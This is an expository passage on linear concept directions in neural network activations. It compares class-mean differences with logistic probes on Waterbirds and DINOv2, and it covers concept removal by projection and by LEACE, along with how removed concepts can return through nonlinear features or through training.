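Fel and colleagues used the Waterbirds task, in which a classifier must tell land birds from water birds. In the 2,066 training images, every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land, so the classifier could predict the labels from either the bird or the background. To encourage the classifier to use the bird, they estimated a background direction in DINOv2's activations and penalised the classifier when its score changed along that direction.

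Making a classifier ignore the background requires the pattern, which is the direction v that the activations move along when the background changes. A classifier with weights r is unaffected by that change only if r·v = 0. Choosing r perpendicular to the filter doesn't ensure this. In the two-channel example, r = (2, −1) is perpendicular to the filter (1, 2), but the score it gives still differs by 6 between the two class means.

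To move gradually from one direction to the other, Fel and colleagues used a family of directions from an older statistical method called continuum regression. Let R²(v) be the squared correlation between the concept and the activations' position along a unit vector v, and let V(v) be the variance of that position. For each value of γ, the method picks the v that maximises

R²(v) × V(v)^γ

At γ = 0, only the correlation matters, and the best v is Fisher's direction. At γ = 1, with equally common classes, the product simplifies to (v·δ)²/4, where δ is the class-mean difference, so the best v points along δ. As γ grows without limit, the best v approaches the first principal component, regardless of the concept. In the two-channel example, the filter has a higher R² than the class-mean difference (0.84 against 0.69), but the variance along it is lower (0.53 against 3.27).

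The researchers judged each direction by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst. With Fisher's direction, it was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a small neural network, lower than with an ordinary logistic probe. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, stayed level between about 1 and 2, and then fell. Penalties along the class-mean difference, which is at the start of that plateau, gave more than 94%. The neural network did about 1.5 points better near γ = 1.5, so the class-mean difference is a good direction and easy to compute, but not uniquely best.

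*Probing the Probes* reports less favourable results for it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested whether each direction represented only the object or also its surroundings. They pasted the objects onto random backgrounds and measured how much of the positive evidence for a concept came from inside the object's outline. They also included probes trained to match those outlines.

| Test | Logistic probe | Class-mean difference | Probe trained on outlines |
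|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 82.9% | 80.4% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy with random backgrounds | 55.1% | 53.5% | 59.0% |
| Positive evidence from inside the object | 16.1% | 14.3% | 23.1% |

All three did poorly with random backgrounds, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. The class-mean difference came last by a small margin in both tests of alignment. With more training images, the logistic probes became more accurate, but the class-mean difference didn't.

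The disagreement comes largely from the data. A class-mean difference includes everything that differs between the classes on average. If 80% of horse pictures contain grass and 20% of other pictures do, and the two contributions simply add, the class-mean difference is the horse direction plus 0.6 times the grass direction. Adding more pictures of the same kind only makes the estimate of that mixture more precise. Fel and colleagues had photographs of each bird on both backgrounds, so the bird cancelled out of the difference and the background remained. The class-mean difference gives the direction of a concept when the examples differ only in that concept. Pairing examples carefully probably matters more than choosing between a mean and a probe.

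The image study by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also conflicts with the language-model studies in finding a surprisingly high average cosine between logistic directions and class-mean differences. This may be because its training sets were small. Logistic regression that starts from zero moves first along the class-mean difference, and 100 examples contain little information about which noise to cancel, so further training would tend to tilt the weights less from that direction.

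### Removing a concept

A researcher may want to remove a concept, such as an applicant's gender, from a model's activations so that the model can't use it. An obvious method is to train a probe for the concept and project out the probe's weight vector, which means setting every activation vector's component in that direction to zero.

In Haufe's example this works badly. The class-mean difference is (3, 0), and the part of it along (1, 2) is (0.6, 1.2). Projecting out (1, 2) therefore leaves a mean difference of

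(3, 0) − (0.6, 1.2) = (2.4, −1.2)

which is still 89% as long as the original. The old probe now gives every input the same score and looks as if it has lost the concept. A new probe trained on what remains is 90% accurate, compared with 99% before the removal. Projecting out the class-mean difference instead leaves only x₂, which has the same distribution in both classes, so every new probe is reduced to guessing.

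Belrose and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2023. They showed that a linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess if and only if the class means differ. The result holds for logistic loss and other convex losses, whose curves never bend downwards.

Under logistic loss, a linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess exactly when the two class means differ. Suppose first that the means coincide. Logistic loss is convex, so replacing every score in a class with that class's average score can't raise the average loss. Both classes have the same average score, so the replacement is a constant guess that does at least as well as the classifier. Now suppose the means differ, with δ the positive class's mean minus the negative class's, and a fraction p of the examples are positive. The best constant guess gives every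 input a confidence of p. At that point the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)δ, which isn't zero, so a small step of the weights along δ lowers the loss.

The guarantee applies to loss, not accuracy. Suppose a single feature equals 1 for 90% of positive inputs and −9 for the rest, and equals −1 for 90% of negative inputs and 9 for the rest. Both class means are zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies 90% of inputs correctly. The other 10% are so far on the wrong side that no linear score has a lower average loss than a constant.

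LEACE, the removal method that Belrose and colleagues introduced, uses both the filter and the pattern. It uses the filter w to estimate how much of the concept an input contains, then subtracts that amount along the class-mean difference:

x − (w·x / w·δ) δ

The formula assumes that the inputs average to zero. In the two-channel example, it turns (x₁, x₂) into (−2x₂, x₂), which has the same mean in both classes but keeps the noise that the two channels share. LEACE produces an average squared change of 2.67 in the activations, compared with 3.27 for projecting out the class-mean difference.

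None of these methods removes information that only a curved boundary could detect. If one class has values of x near −1 and 1 and the other has values near 0, the classes can have the same mean, but |x| still separates them. Two ReLU units can compute |x|, since |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x), so a later layer can make the concept linearly readable again.

Fel and colleagues observed this when they applied LEACE to the background at layer 9 of DINOv2 while training the whole network on Waterbirds. At that layer, the original direction detected the background with an AUROC of 0.44, a newly trained linear probe reached 0.59, and a non-linear probe was still above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. The class means had become equal, but the classes still differed in their covariances.

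Training can also change the direction along which a network encodes a concept, so a fixed direction may no longer capture it. When Fel and colleagues penalised the classifier's use of the original background direction and let the rest of the network keep learning, the network began to encode the background along a new direction that the penalty didn't cover. Recomputing the class-mean difference every 50 training steps tracked this change, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%. With 5,000 steps between updates, the classifier came to depend on the background again before each update.
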